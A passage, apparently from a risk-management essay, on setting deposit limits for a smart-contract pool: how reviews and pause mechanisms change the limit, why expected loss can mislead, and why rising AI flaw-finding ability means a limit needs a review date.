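Under these assumptions, the third review adds about $100,000 to the limit, while a delay and a pause that usually work add almost $6 million. The 80% is a guess. It could be close to zero for a pool that hides its transactions, since nobody would know when to pause it.

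An expected loss can also look affordable when the full loss would not be. In the second row, the team has about a 7% chance of losing the whole $1.4 million. If its users couldn't bear that loss, a better limit is the amount the team could repay from reserves or insurance, even if the formula allows more.

The value of a is the hardest to estimate, and it can change even when the code stays the same. Orchard's flaw went unreported for four years, so a team that set a from that record in early May 2026 would have chosen a low number. By the end of the month, a publicly released model could find the flaw. The limit therefore needs a review date. If a much stronger model comes out before the team can rescan the contract, the cautious choice is to stop taking new deposits until the rescan is done.
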